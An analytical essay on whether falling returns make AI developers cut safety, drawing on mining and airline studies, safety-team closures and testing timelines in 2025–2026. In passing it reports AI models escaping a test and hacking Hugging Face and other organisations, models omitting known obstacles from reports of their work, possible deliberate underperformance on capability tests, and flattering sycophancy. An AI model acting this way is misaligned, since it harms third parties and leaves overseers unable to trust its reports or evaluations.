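Customers suffer as well as workers. Cohn and Wardlaw cite Phillips and Sertsios, who found in 2013 that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals. They also cite a working paper in which Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam found that firms with more debt were more likely to recall products. Recalls are the closer parallel to AI because buyers usually can't see the defect at the time of sale. Pressure from lenders may also make firms less safe. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces become more dangerous for rank-and-file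 employees after a firm breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors press it to cut costs.

An older study by Filer and Golbe found, by contrast, that firms with more debt had fewer violations of federal safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw respond that the study had a small sample and did not compare each firm with itself over time. They add that a firm can save money on safety in ways that make injuries more likely without breaking any rules. Similarly, an AI developer could fully follow its published safety policy while dropping safety research that the policy does not require.

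Firms seem to cut safety spending partly because they do not know how much money it saves them. Cohn and Wardlaw report that companies generally do not track what they spend on workplace safety, and that its benefits come slowly and are hard to quantify. They roughly estimate that each injury costs the employer about $99,000. If so, some of these firms were cutting spending that would have paid for itself.

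### When the product sells for less

A firm can lose money because its costs rise, its loans fall due or its customers disappear. Only the loss of customers also makes the firm's time less valuable. The mining study by Charles and colleagues separates this cause from the others, which most of the studies above do not do. It followed about 1,750 American metal mines between 1983 and 2015. Each mine had to report its injuries to the government every quarter, and world markets set the prices of the 16 commodities the mines produced.

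These prices often moved for reasons unrelated to American mines. After the Soviet Union broke up, for example, Russia sold large amounts of aluminium abroad. The price of aluminium fell, while the prices of other metals hardly changed. Charles and colleagues could therefore compare mines whose metal had become cheaper with those whose metal had not.

After a 10% rise in price, a mine's workers put in about 3.3% more hours in the next quarter and had about 1.5% more injuries for the same amount of work. Inspectors on routine visits found about 1.3% more violations of safety rules, and about 0.5% more violations they attributed to high negligence by the operator. The estimates assume that mines respond equally to rises and falls in price, so they imply that a 10% fall would reduce injuries and violations by the same amounts. But a mine might speed up in a boom more readily than it slows down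 in a bust.

New workers explain some of the increase. After prices rose, injuries to miners who had been at the mine for less than six months increased about three times as fast as injuries to other miners. The effect also appeared to be larger underground, where a mine can dig new tunnels when prices are high, than at surface mines, which must stay within a planned pit. This is what we would expect if the danger comes from expanding production.

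Charles and colleagues measured the financing effect separately by looking at companies that own several mines. If the price of silver rises, a company with a silver mine and a gold mine has more money to spend on both. An hour of work in the gold mine is worth no more than before, so the silver price affects that mine only through the extra cash.

They found the expected pattern in 336 mines owned by 79 firms. When the price of the metals produced by a mine's sister mines rose by 10%, injuries at that mine fell by about 0.2%. When the price of its own metal rose by 10%, its injuries increased by about 1.2%. The first result was much the same for sister mines in other counties, so the company was probably not just moving workers between sites. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company did not produce had no effect.

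This doesn't mean that the opportunity-cost effect is six times as strong, because only part of a sister mine's windfall reaches any one mine, and Charles and colleagues could not observe how much. The 1.2% is also a net figure, since a higher price for a mine's own metal gives it more cash as well as a reason to hurry. The study does establish that both effects exist and that, in these mines, changes in demand mattered more on balance.

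The effects of extra cash and hurried work came closer to cancelling out at standalone mines. A 10% rise in price increased injuries by about 0.7% at these mines, compared with 1.6% at mines that belonged to larger groups. This is probably because a standalone mine has nobody else to pay for its equipment, so extra cash improves its safety more and offsets more of the harm from hurried work. In a downturn, a standalone mine's safety would improve less, because the loss of cash would offset more of the benefit of slower work. Both the standalone effect and the gap between the two groups are only marginally significant, so either could be due to chance.

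These results explain how two older findings can both be right. Poorer firms have more accidents than richer ones, yet Ruhm and others found that workplace injury rates rise in economic booms, when most firms are doing well. During a boom, firms have the money for safety, but they also have a reason not to spend time on it.

A mine also slows down when its operator becomes more afraid of accidents, which the model represents as a rise in κ. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues studied how mining disasters affect other mines in the same state. In the second year after a disaster, accident rates at those mines were 18 to 80% lower, and productivity was 11% lower. If coal mines responded to prices as metal mines do, the coal price would have to fall by about 73% to reduce injuries by 18%, the low end of that range. The 73% figure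 extrapolates far beyond the price changes used to make the estimate, but it is so large that fear of another disaster probably reduces accidents much more than weak demand does.

This makes the autumn of 2026 hard to interpret. AI models had broken into outside companies' systems in the months before the correction. If developers became more careful afterwards, they may have been responding mainly to the break-ins rather than to falling returns.

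### Fewer accidents or fewer reports

Injuries might only appear to fall in a downturn. In research on recessions, Boone, van Ours and colleagues raised the possibility that workers who fear for their jobs don't report injuries because doing so could make them more likely to be dismissed. If so, a low metal price would reduce the number of reports without making anyone safer.

Charles and colleagues tested whether reporting explains the rise by looking at injuries that are hard to hide. After a 10% increase in price, total injuries rose by about 1.4%, traumatic injuries (those from a single event, such as a fall) by about 1.0%, and severe injuries (those that kill or permanently disable workers or keep them off work for at least a day) by about 0.5%. The effect on severe injuries is statistically significant, so reporting cannot explain the whole increase, but it might explain a good part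 of it.

The drop from 1.4% to 0.5% probably exaggerates the problem, though. Many mines had no injuries in a given quarter, so Charles and colleagues added a small constant to every count before taking logarithms. This tends to shrink the estimates for rarer events. The inspections are useful additional evidence because they do not depend on miners' willingness to report injuries.

Rose faced a related difficulty in studying airlines. A careful airline may report more of its close calls than a careless one, so a high number of reported incidents can be a good sign.

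Both problems would be worse at AI developers. Often only the developer's own staff know that a model misbehaved in testing, and they may be slower to raise concerns during layoffs. A company trying to raise money also has reasons to keep failures quiet. A fall in disclosed AI incidents during the correction would therefore be weak evidence that the models had become safer.

### How much of this applies to AI developers

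Metal mines do not race one another, because a single American mine is too small to affect the world price and the ore it leaves in the ground this year will still be there next year. A mine that delays loses this month's profit, M in the formula for the cost of delay, but it has no equivalent of L, the loss from letting a rival get ahead. The mining results therefore support the idea that a developer will take more time when its current sales are worth less, but they offer no evidence that it will stop worrying about its competitors. If developers hurry mainly to stay in the lead, weak sales might barely slow them down.

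A mine is less dangerous when it is less active, because fewer people are digging in fewer risky places. An AI developer with disappointing sales still has the models it has already trained, and the danger grows with each more capable model. A 10% fall in price made mines modestly safer, but an improvement of that size would do little to offset this danger.

Mines get quick feedback as well. The average mine in the study had almost two injuries a quarter, so a manager who cut training too far would soon find out. An AI developer could halve its work on catastrophic risk and see nothing go wrong for years, even if the cut had doubled the chance of a disaster. That makes such work easier to cut when cash is short. It also weakens the opportunity-cost effect, because making a month of testing cheaper leads to more testing only if somebody at the company wants it. The cost of injuries gives mine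 managers that motive, but for catastrophic AI risk it has to come from regulators or from the convictions of the people in charge. None of these studies measured how well such convictions hold up when money is short.

The financial position of some AI developers has no precedent in this research. OpenAI's operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was below −100%. The standard deviation in Rose's airline data was 7.6 percentage points, so her estimate can't sensibly be extended that far. OpenAI's investors had also agreed to fund large losses, whereas an airline's losses usually mean that something has gone wrong. It is more useful to compare firms by whether they can get more money. On that basis, Google DeepMind is more like a mine in a large group, and OpenAI is more like a standalone mine or one of Rose's smaller airlines. If the pattern holds, weak demand should be better for safety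 at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI.

Regulation probably limited the changes in the older industries. American law requires four regular inspections a year at underground mines and two at surface mines, and the Federal Aviation Administration supervises the airlines. Frontier AI developers had no oversight this regular in 2026, and even METR's review of Anthropic depended on the company's cooperation. Developers are therefore freer than mine operators to raise or cut safety spending.

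The two main studies also lead to different advice about which companies a regulator should watch. Rose thought her results could help direct extra inspections, and they point to smaller airlines with falling profits. Charles and colleagues suggest that it may be best to vary the severity of enforcement with demand, which in the mines they studied would mean being strictest when business is good. In December 2026, a regulator following Rose would have sent an inspector to OpenAI, whose losses were growing, while one following Charles and colleagues would have sent an inspector to Anthropic, whose customers wanted more computing than it could supply.

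## Cuts to safety teams

Suppose a developer employs 300 safety staff at $1 million each per year, including shares and overheads. Closing the team would save $300 million a year, about 0.16% of the average of $188 billion a year that OpenAI has promised to pay for computing power. A shortage of cash is therefore a poor explanation, by itself, for closing a safety team. AI companies have closed several such teams, most of them while money was plentiful.

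### What a closure saves and what it costs

If OpenAI kept losing money at its third-quarter 2026 rate, closing a team of 300 would make its reserves last about a week longer. To save 1% of the average compute bill, the company would have to lay off almost 1,900 people, five times the 373 safety staff that Olson counted across four labs.

The team's computing power costs more than its salaries. OpenAI's costs ran at about $84 billion a year in that quarter. If half of this went on compute and safety researchers used 5% of that compute, their share would cost about $2.1 billion a year, seven times the pay of the 300 researchers. OpenAI owes most of that money whether or not the team uses the chips, so cutting the team's compute would free chips but save little cash. A manager therefore has more reason to make the cut when short of chips than when short of cash, and chips tend to be scarcest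 in a boom.

Closing a safety team may also make it harder to recruit engineers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that many recruits to his company, Anthropic, joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He adds that rivals took more interest in the practice after candidates turned them down over it. He has an interest in believing this, but if he is right, a safety team offsets part of its cost by attracting engineers. This benefit would shrink in a bust, when developers hire less and engineers have fewer offers.

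A company short of cash can still lay off safety staff when it cuts every department. At a small developer, where salaries are large relative to the compute bill, closing the safety team could save a meaningful amount.

Other motives are more plausible for the large developers. Managers may want to release models faster. OpenAI took in about $4 billion a month in late 2026, so if a new model raised revenue by 10%, delaying it a month for a safety review would cost more than the safety team's annual pay. Managers may also fall out with the team, or decide not to replace leaders who resign. If they want the company to do fewer things, other projects that earn little should close at about the same time. If they want to show investors that costs are low, the closure should come shortly before a listing and should remove jobs, since moving people between teams does not reduce the wage bill.

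### The technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic. When interest rates rose and online advertising weakened in 2022, they laid off tens of thousands of people. Several also shrank or closed teams working on AI ethics or on trust and safety, which covers abuse, fraud and dangerous content.

| Company | Cut across the company | Cuts and closures in safety and ethics groups |
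|---|---|---|
| Twitter, November 2022 | About 50% | About 15% of trust and safety staff, and almost all of the machine-learning ethics team |
| Twitter, by spring 2023 | About 80% | 30% of trust and safety staff, and 80% of the engineers among them |
| Meta, September 2022 to December 2023 | About 23% | The Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people |
| Microsoft, early 2023 | Just under 5% | The last seven or so members of the ethics and society team |
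| Google, January 2023 | About 6% | Reportedly about a third of Jigsaw, a unit that studies extremism and disinformation |

Twitter is the only one of these companies for which outsiders can compare trust and safety staff with the rest of the workforce. Yoel Roth, then its head of trust and safety, gave the 15% figure right after the first layoffs. Elon Musk, the company's new owner, told the BBC in April 2023 that Twitter's staff had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. Twitter gave the later trust and safety numbers to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

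On these figures, Twitter cut its trust and safety staff less than the rest of its staff. But the 30% figure appears to count contract moderators, while Musk was talking about employees, so the true gap was probably smaller. The engineers who built the tools for finding abuse lost their jobs at about the same rate as everybody else.

Small ethics teams did much worse, but the list is a biased sample because reporters seldom write about the ethics teams that companies keep. Microsoft, for example, lost seven people, but it said in May 2023 that nearly 350 worked on responsible AI, a little over a third of them full time. The cut was about 2% if all 350 count, or 5 or 6% if only full-time staff do, which is close to the cut across the company.

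According to the newsletter Platformer, which broke the story, the ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven, mostly by transferring people elsewhere in Microsoft. The company kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules. The ethics team had helped product designers work out how to apply them.

The layoffs don't show that companies cut safety and ethics staff as a whole more than other staff. Companies did get rid of small teams that advised on products or questioned them, and kept more of the people who dealt with abuse every day. Advertisers and regulators notice when moderation fails, but a lack of advice is harder to notice, and so is a lack of research on catastrophic risk.

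Only Twitter was plainly short of cash. Musk's purchase had left it with about $13 billion of debt, and he said it was losing more than $4 million a day. Meta spent about $28 billion buying back its own shares in 2022, and Microsoft and Google's parent company each made more than $50 billion in profit that year.

Pressure to release products quickly explains Microsoft's closure of its ethics team better than falling returns on AI do. Platformer obtained a recording of an October 2022 meeting in which a Microsoft vice-president told the team that top executives wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft closed what remained of the team in March 2023, weeks after adding a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Technology companies in general were cutting back at the time, but the expected return on AI was rising steeply.

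### Four teams at OpenAI

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. Because this amount was fixed, the team's share would shrink as OpenAI added computing power. After a fourfold increase, the promised amount would make up only 5% of the total.

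The team never received even that much compute. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI declined its requests. According to Fortune's sources, Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source said that the lack of chips had held back its more ambitious ideas.

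OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. It said that it would fold the work into its other research. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Chips were scarce, and OpenAI gave other work priority over the safety team's. The problem was not a lack of money, since investors had valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion in a sale of employees' shares in February 2024.

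The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how well prepared the company and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people). In October 2024, only three weeks after raising $6.6 billion, OpenAI closed the team instead of replacing its head, Miles Brundage, who had chosen to leave. Brundage said he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent. His colleagues moved to other teams.

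Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* adds a smaller unit, Mission Alignment, which OpenAI closed in early 2026. The fourth and most disputed case is OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Just weeks earlier, some of the company's models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, OpenAI reportedly said it was streamlining before its IPO. Altman had asked employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

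OpenAI then denied that it had disbanded anything. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, a spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all of whom reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, separate senior staff are responsible for separate dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those staff still make up a team.

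Nobody seems to have lost a job. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic in February and stayed to work on self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overall view. This could matter for an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which involved both hacking skill and models going beyond their instructions. A cybersecurity group might deal only with the hacking and leave the models' failure to follow instructions to another team. Whether that happens at OpenAI depends on how well Jain's office coordinates the work, which outsiders can't see.

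OpenAI wasn't short of money this time either. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the company's annual revenue had risen from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August. OpenAI had also just bought back nearly $7 billion of its own shares, enough to pay the 300 people in the opening example for 23 years.

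A narrower focus explains the team's reorganisation better than a wish to look lean before an IPO, since OpenAI also closed Sora, its video generation app, which had nothing to do with safety. The timing does fit the IPO explanation, because OpenAI was still preparing to list when it reorganised the team. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman announced on 12 September that the listing would be delayed until 2027. But a reorganisation without job losses makes a company look simpler without making it cheaper to run.

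The departures around that time are also consistent with a general upheaval. OpenAI lost its head of safety, ethics chief and chief futurist, but also its chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer. Safety staff may not have been singled out, in which case OpenAI's managers reorganised the people who assess catastrophic risks much as they would have reorganised a sales department.

OpenAI closed or broke up these four teams within about 26 months, all before the correction began. If it closes another in 2027, the closure alone will be weak evidence that the fall in AI valuations caused it. Evidence that OpenAI actually dismissed safety researchers, or moved chips from them to product teams, would be more informative.

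### Google, Meta and xAI

Google moved a 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the part of the company that handles governments and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats.

The transfer by itself saves Google no money, since the 90 people are still on its payroll, and Alphabet was making large profits anyway. But safety staff inside a lab can talk to the researchers training a model and may be able to test it before it is finished, while staff in a policy department have to ask for that access. The move could also help, because people who do not report to the lab's managers may find it easier to criticise them, but only if the team kept its access to unreleased models. This change might not show up in a count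 of Google's safety staff.

In June 2026, Meta hired the founders and employees of Virtue AI, a startup that made tools for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses and for blocking harmful behaviour while they run. Meta let them go about four months later, apparently because of friction. Its spokesperson said that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned", and People Matters, relaying a report by Semafor, attributes the split to different ways of working. Two of the three founders were to report to one executive and the third to another, which probably made it harder to keep the group together.

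Meta said that its AI lab remained committed to work on safety, alignment and frontier risk. The split came at about the time AI shares began to fall, so it is the only one of these cases that the fall could have caused. But Meta funds its AI work largely from advertising, and saving a dozen or even a hundred salaries would barely affect its finances.

xAI had almost no safety team to cut. Olson counted two or three safety staff in the whole company. By early 2026, half of xAI's founders had left, and Musk, who runs the company, said he had parted with some people in a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* gives a different account from former employees. One said many people had grown disillusioned with the company's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. Another said xAI did no safety work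 and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship.

These complaints come from people who left, some of whom also complained that xAI was only catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which has little to do with safety. Lack of money again explains little, because xAI had just merged with SpaceX, and several of those who left used their money from the merger to start companies. An owner who does not want safety work will not pay for it in good years either, so a bust could reduce xAI's safety staff by at most two or three people.

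### Staff and computing power moved into safety

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also moved resources towards safety. By 18 August, about three weeks after the reported end of the Preparedness team, OpenAI had paused some of its training and shifted resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

Much of this went into monitoring models while OpenAI trains and tests them. OpenAI aims to alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, the teams are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the monitoring takes "meaningful compute". According to Fortune (2026), the company estimates that the new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training, and says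 it "incurred great cost" in building them.

OpenAI also reportedly moved 5 to 10% of its computing power to safety. If compute makes up half of its costs, as assumed earlier, that would be worth $2 billion to $4 billion a year, or seven to fourteen times the pay of 300 people. It is unclear whether the figure includes the monitoring. If it does, much of the compute is used to supervise ordinary training, and less is left for the kind of long-term research that the Superalignment team wanted chips for.

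Anthropic mostly moved existing staff into safety work. It reportedly transferred about 150 product engineers to safety and security work in August 2026. On 30 November, it announced a second round of transfers. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. They were to work on alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend), security, monitoring and safeguards.

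That is a lot of people for this field, since Olson's count, leaving out OpenAI and xAI, comes to about 170 safety staff at the other two labs combined. But not all of the new arrivals are safety researchers. Part of the effort goes to protecting Anthropic's models from theft. This keeps a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it, but it also protects the company's most valuable property, so Anthropic would have some reason to pay for it even if it didn't care about catastrophic risk.

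All of these figures, including those reported in Business Insider and MIT Technology Review, come from the companies themselves, and outsiders cannot check them. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, makes the same complaint about the training delay that Anthropic announced with the second round. Outsiders saw neither the original date nor the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. Anthropic also has not said how many people worked on safety before, so outsiders cannot calculate the increase and will not be able to tell when the engineers return to their old teams.

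Anthropic had plenty of cash when it announced the second round, eleven days after its record listing. However, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's market value had fallen from $2 trillion on the first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion. Losing a third of its value therefore did not stop Anthropic from putting more people on safety while it had cash. It is much less clear what a developer would do if it were running low on cash.

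Anthropic's customers wanted more computing than it could supply, so it was not taking advantage of weak demand either. Fear of another incident is a more likely cause of the August moves. Anthropic had disclosed at the end of July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Fortune (2026) reports that some in the industry also credited an open letter, endorsed by both companies, that asked for government help to build a way to slow AI development. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the November delay, which he described as proactive.

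Moving an engineer to safety work costs a developer almost no extra cash, because it already pays the engineer's salary. The developer loses whatever the engineer would otherwise have built, but that is worth less when sales are weak. A developer with disappointing demand could therefore expand its safety staff cheaply, even while losing money, and reverse the decision just as cheaply. An engineer who came from the team that trains new models still knows how to train them, and would be an obvious person to call back if a rival released something better.

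The people a developer moves into safety do not replace the teams it has closed. Most of their work is building monitors, fixing security holes and improving training data, which engineers can do under their usual managers. OpenAI's Preparedness team had to judge whether a model was too dangerous, which might mean telling those managers to stop. OpenAI had just broken up that team in August 2026, when it may well have been putting more computing power into safety than ever before.

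## Pressure to release products sooner

A developer can keep all its safety researchers and still give them less time to test each model. A fall in returns could plausibly lead to this, because a company that has spent billions on a data center wants it to earn money. In theory, though, money already spent should not affect when a company releases a model.

Suppose a developer has spent *D* on chips and has a finished model that it can release now or after six more weeks of testing. It expects to earn *R₁* if it releases now and *R₂* if it waits. Its profit is therefore

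*R₁ − D* if it releases now, or *R₂ − D* if it waits.

The difference is R₁ − R₂, whatever the chips cost. Unpaid bills also cancel out if the developer cannot avoid them. Anthropic expects to pay some of its compute commitments by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). It owes most of that money whether or not it uses the compute, so releasing a model six weeks earlier would barely change the bill.

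### Why past spending matters anyway

Chips lose value quickly. Technology companies typically write off servers over five or six years, and newer chips can do the same work more cheaply well before then. A developer therefore has only a few years to earn back what it paid. This is a good reason to keep the chips in use, but the developer can do that by running an older model instead of releasing a new one sooner.

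Investors and lenders probably add more pressure, because they look closely at recent growth. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public prospectus left a space for its October run rate, an unusually recent figure for a share sale. Henry Blodget, a former Wall Street analyst, had calculated that the company's monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February 2026 to 4% in September. If a company in that position delays a launch from October to November, investors see a weak October, even if the company earns the money later.

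A new model is one of the few things that can raise an AI company's revenue within weeks. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use, so a popular release raises revenue almost at once. According to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026), the company's quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% at the end of 2025 to 132% in early 2026, and its prospectus lists the model Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, among the reasons.

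Understanding AI puts Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 at $4.7 billion. If growth had stayed at 48%, revenue would have been about $3.0 billion, so the faster growth brought in an extra $1.7 billion, or $130 million a week. Opus 4.5 doesn't account for all of the increase, because Anthropic also launched Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, in January and was spending far more on advertising. OpenAI's sales show a similar link with its models. Hindustan Times reports that they surged after it launched GPT-6 in September. The link is less clear for GPT-6.2, which had a weak debut in mid-November, because sales had already been struggling since the end of September.

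### What a six-week delay costs

If a data center costs $41 billion and its owner writes it off evenly over five years, it loses $8.2 billion of value a year, or about $158 million a week. Six weeks of extra testing would seem to cost $0.95 billion. If the owner expects the data center to last only three years, the figure rises to almost $1.6 billion.

But while researchers test a finished model, most of the data center's chips can go on serving customers with the existing model, and others can train the next one. The $0.95 billion of lost value is the same whether or not the developer waits. By waiting, the developer gives up the extra profit the new model would have earned over the old one, plus the use of whatever chips the tests need.

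For OpenAI, that amount is probably smaller. If a new model raised its $50 billion run rate by 10%, the model would bring in an extra $96 million a week, or about $580 million over six weeks. If OpenAI had to spend half of that new revenue on renting chips to handle the additional use, the delay would cost it about $290 million. If it could instead use idle chips it was already paying for, the delay would cost nearly the full $580 million.

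| Assumption | Profit lost in a six-week delay |
|---|---|
| New model adds 10% to revenue, and OpenAI rents chips to serve it | $290 million |
| New model adds 10%, and OpenAI has idle chips | $580 million |
| New model adds 5%, and OpenAI has idle chips | $290 million |

Past spending can therefore make delay more expensive if it has left a developer with too many chips. What the chips cost is irrelevant, but when some are idle, almost every extra dollar of revenue is profit. This weakens the opportunity-cost effect, under which developers would be expected to take more time when demand is weak. In the table, the new model's appeal to customers could halve without making delay any cheaper if weak demand had also left OpenAI with idle chips.

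Even $580 million is only about 5% of what OpenAI loses in a quarter. The estimate leaves out the loss from letting a rival get ahead, which could be larger. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) describes OpenAI as scrambling to gain ground on Anthropic among business customers. Customers who pay by use can leave quickly, but can also return quickly when a better model arrives, so a developer might fear this loss more than it should.

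When releases are frequent, each week that testing delays a launch also takes away a larger share of the model's time as the company's newest. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 ten or eleven weeks after that. Holding GPT-6 Astra back for six weeks without moving the next launch would have cut its time as the newest model by more than half.

### How long developers test

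The best-known evidence of shorter safety testing comes from the AI investment boom. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its safety testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine new models. They had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. One tester called the change reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, and some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

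OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority and pointed to its automated tools and its testing of "near final" models. Automated tools can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight, but they are less useful for finding dangers that nobody has prepared a question for. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testing a near-final version saves time only if the results still hold after later changes to the model.

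The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the change somewhat. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 before ChatGPT existed, so it had few customers waiting for the model and little reason to hurry. By 2025 it was releasing models more often, and many of them differed less from their predecessors. Investors had just valued the company at $300 billion, so a lack of money can't explain why its testers had so little time. City AM attributes the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI.

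OpenAI responded to the criticism in May 2025 with a public page of safety scores, covering harmful content, jailbreaks, factual errors and whether models follow the right instructions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* adds that several developers had published safety reports months after a launch or not at all. Scores help compare models on known problems, but readers also need to know how long the testers had and which tests they left out.

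### Designing products to hold attention

A developer can also raise revenue by making its existing product harder to stop using. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI attributed the episode to several changes to training, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new signal had weakened another one that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it. More time would not have helped much, since the testers had already noticed the problem and OpenAI gave more weight to its users' approval.

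Many customers wanted a flattering chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was cooler in manner, in August 2025, users complained so strongly that it brought back older models for paying customers and promised to make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", according to Futurism's *Evidence Grows That GPT-5 Is a Bit of a Dud*. A warm manner isn't necessarily dangerous, but the episode shows that a developer can lose customers by correcting a fault they enjoy.

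A product can bring in revenue long before any harm it causes costs the developer anything. Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. A developer that badly needs revenue this quarter will give less weight to a lawsuit that might arrive next year.

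In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3, a strong new model. He told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. GPT-5.2 came out about ten days later. Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops* reports that in January, Altman admitted OpenAI had "screwed up" the model's writing. He said the company had limited bandwidth and had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding.

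OpenAI had probably made that choice before the code red, since it could not have trained the model in ten days. Bad writing is a different problem from bad safety, but users notice bad writing immediately and complain, whereas a neglected safety problem might stay hidden for months. The code red was a response to a competitor rather than to falling returns, and OpenAI could afford to postpone advertising, a new source of income. A company with disappointing revenue would find that harder.

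OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in February and explained her objection in The New York Times. She wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears and relationship troubles, and that an advertising business built on those conversations could give OpenAI reasons to influence users in ways that nobody yet understands. Scripps News reports that she also warned that the company might already be eroding its own principles to maximise engagement.

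OpenAI had addressed much of this in January, when it announced its advertising plans. It said that advertisements would not affect ChatGPT's answers, that it would not sell users' data to advertisers and that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Outsiders cannot easily check the last of these promises. The promises also rule out some of the most obvious ways to earn more from advertising, so they would become more expensive to keep if OpenAI came to depend on that income.

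How much a developer gains from heavy use depends on how it earns revenue. A subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee costs the developer more with every question. When advertisers pay, a longer conversation has room for more advertisements. Anthropic shows no advertisements in Claude, but it also earns more when customers use its models more. However, customers that pay for each task have a reason to notice when a model wastes their time.

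By late 2026, OpenAI's advertising business had reached $3 billion in annualized revenue, about 6% of the company's total, and OpenAI planned to show advertisements more widely. Even if the advertisements cost nothing to run, revenue from them would have to grow almost fifteenfold to cover the company's operating losses. The need for money gave OpenAI a strong reason to expand advertising, though it had started the business well before the correction.

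### Did OpenAI hurry GPT-6.2?

OpenAI had several reasons to hurry when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5.2 and was about to list its shares, and Google launched two models at about the same time. OpenAI was also still trying to raise money with the correction under way.

But neither the motive nor the poor reception is evidence that OpenAI cut its testing short. Mowshowitz found the early feedback unpromising but warned that it was very early. A carefully tested model can still disappoint customers, sometimes because its developer has made it refuse more requests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. These figures come from the company's own marketing, but they don't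 suggest an unfinished product.

The system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with the models, is more informative. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had also found that they resisted jailbreaks less well, and it changed which high-risk requests they would refuse. This fixed only part of the problem, but it shows that testing changed the product before release.

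Several outside groups also tested the models, and the results did not all agree. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress in dangerous biological capabilities since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that Astra recognised some of the tests and, deliberately or not, performed below its real ability. If he is right, OpenAI would have learned little from another month of the same tests and would have needed better ones.

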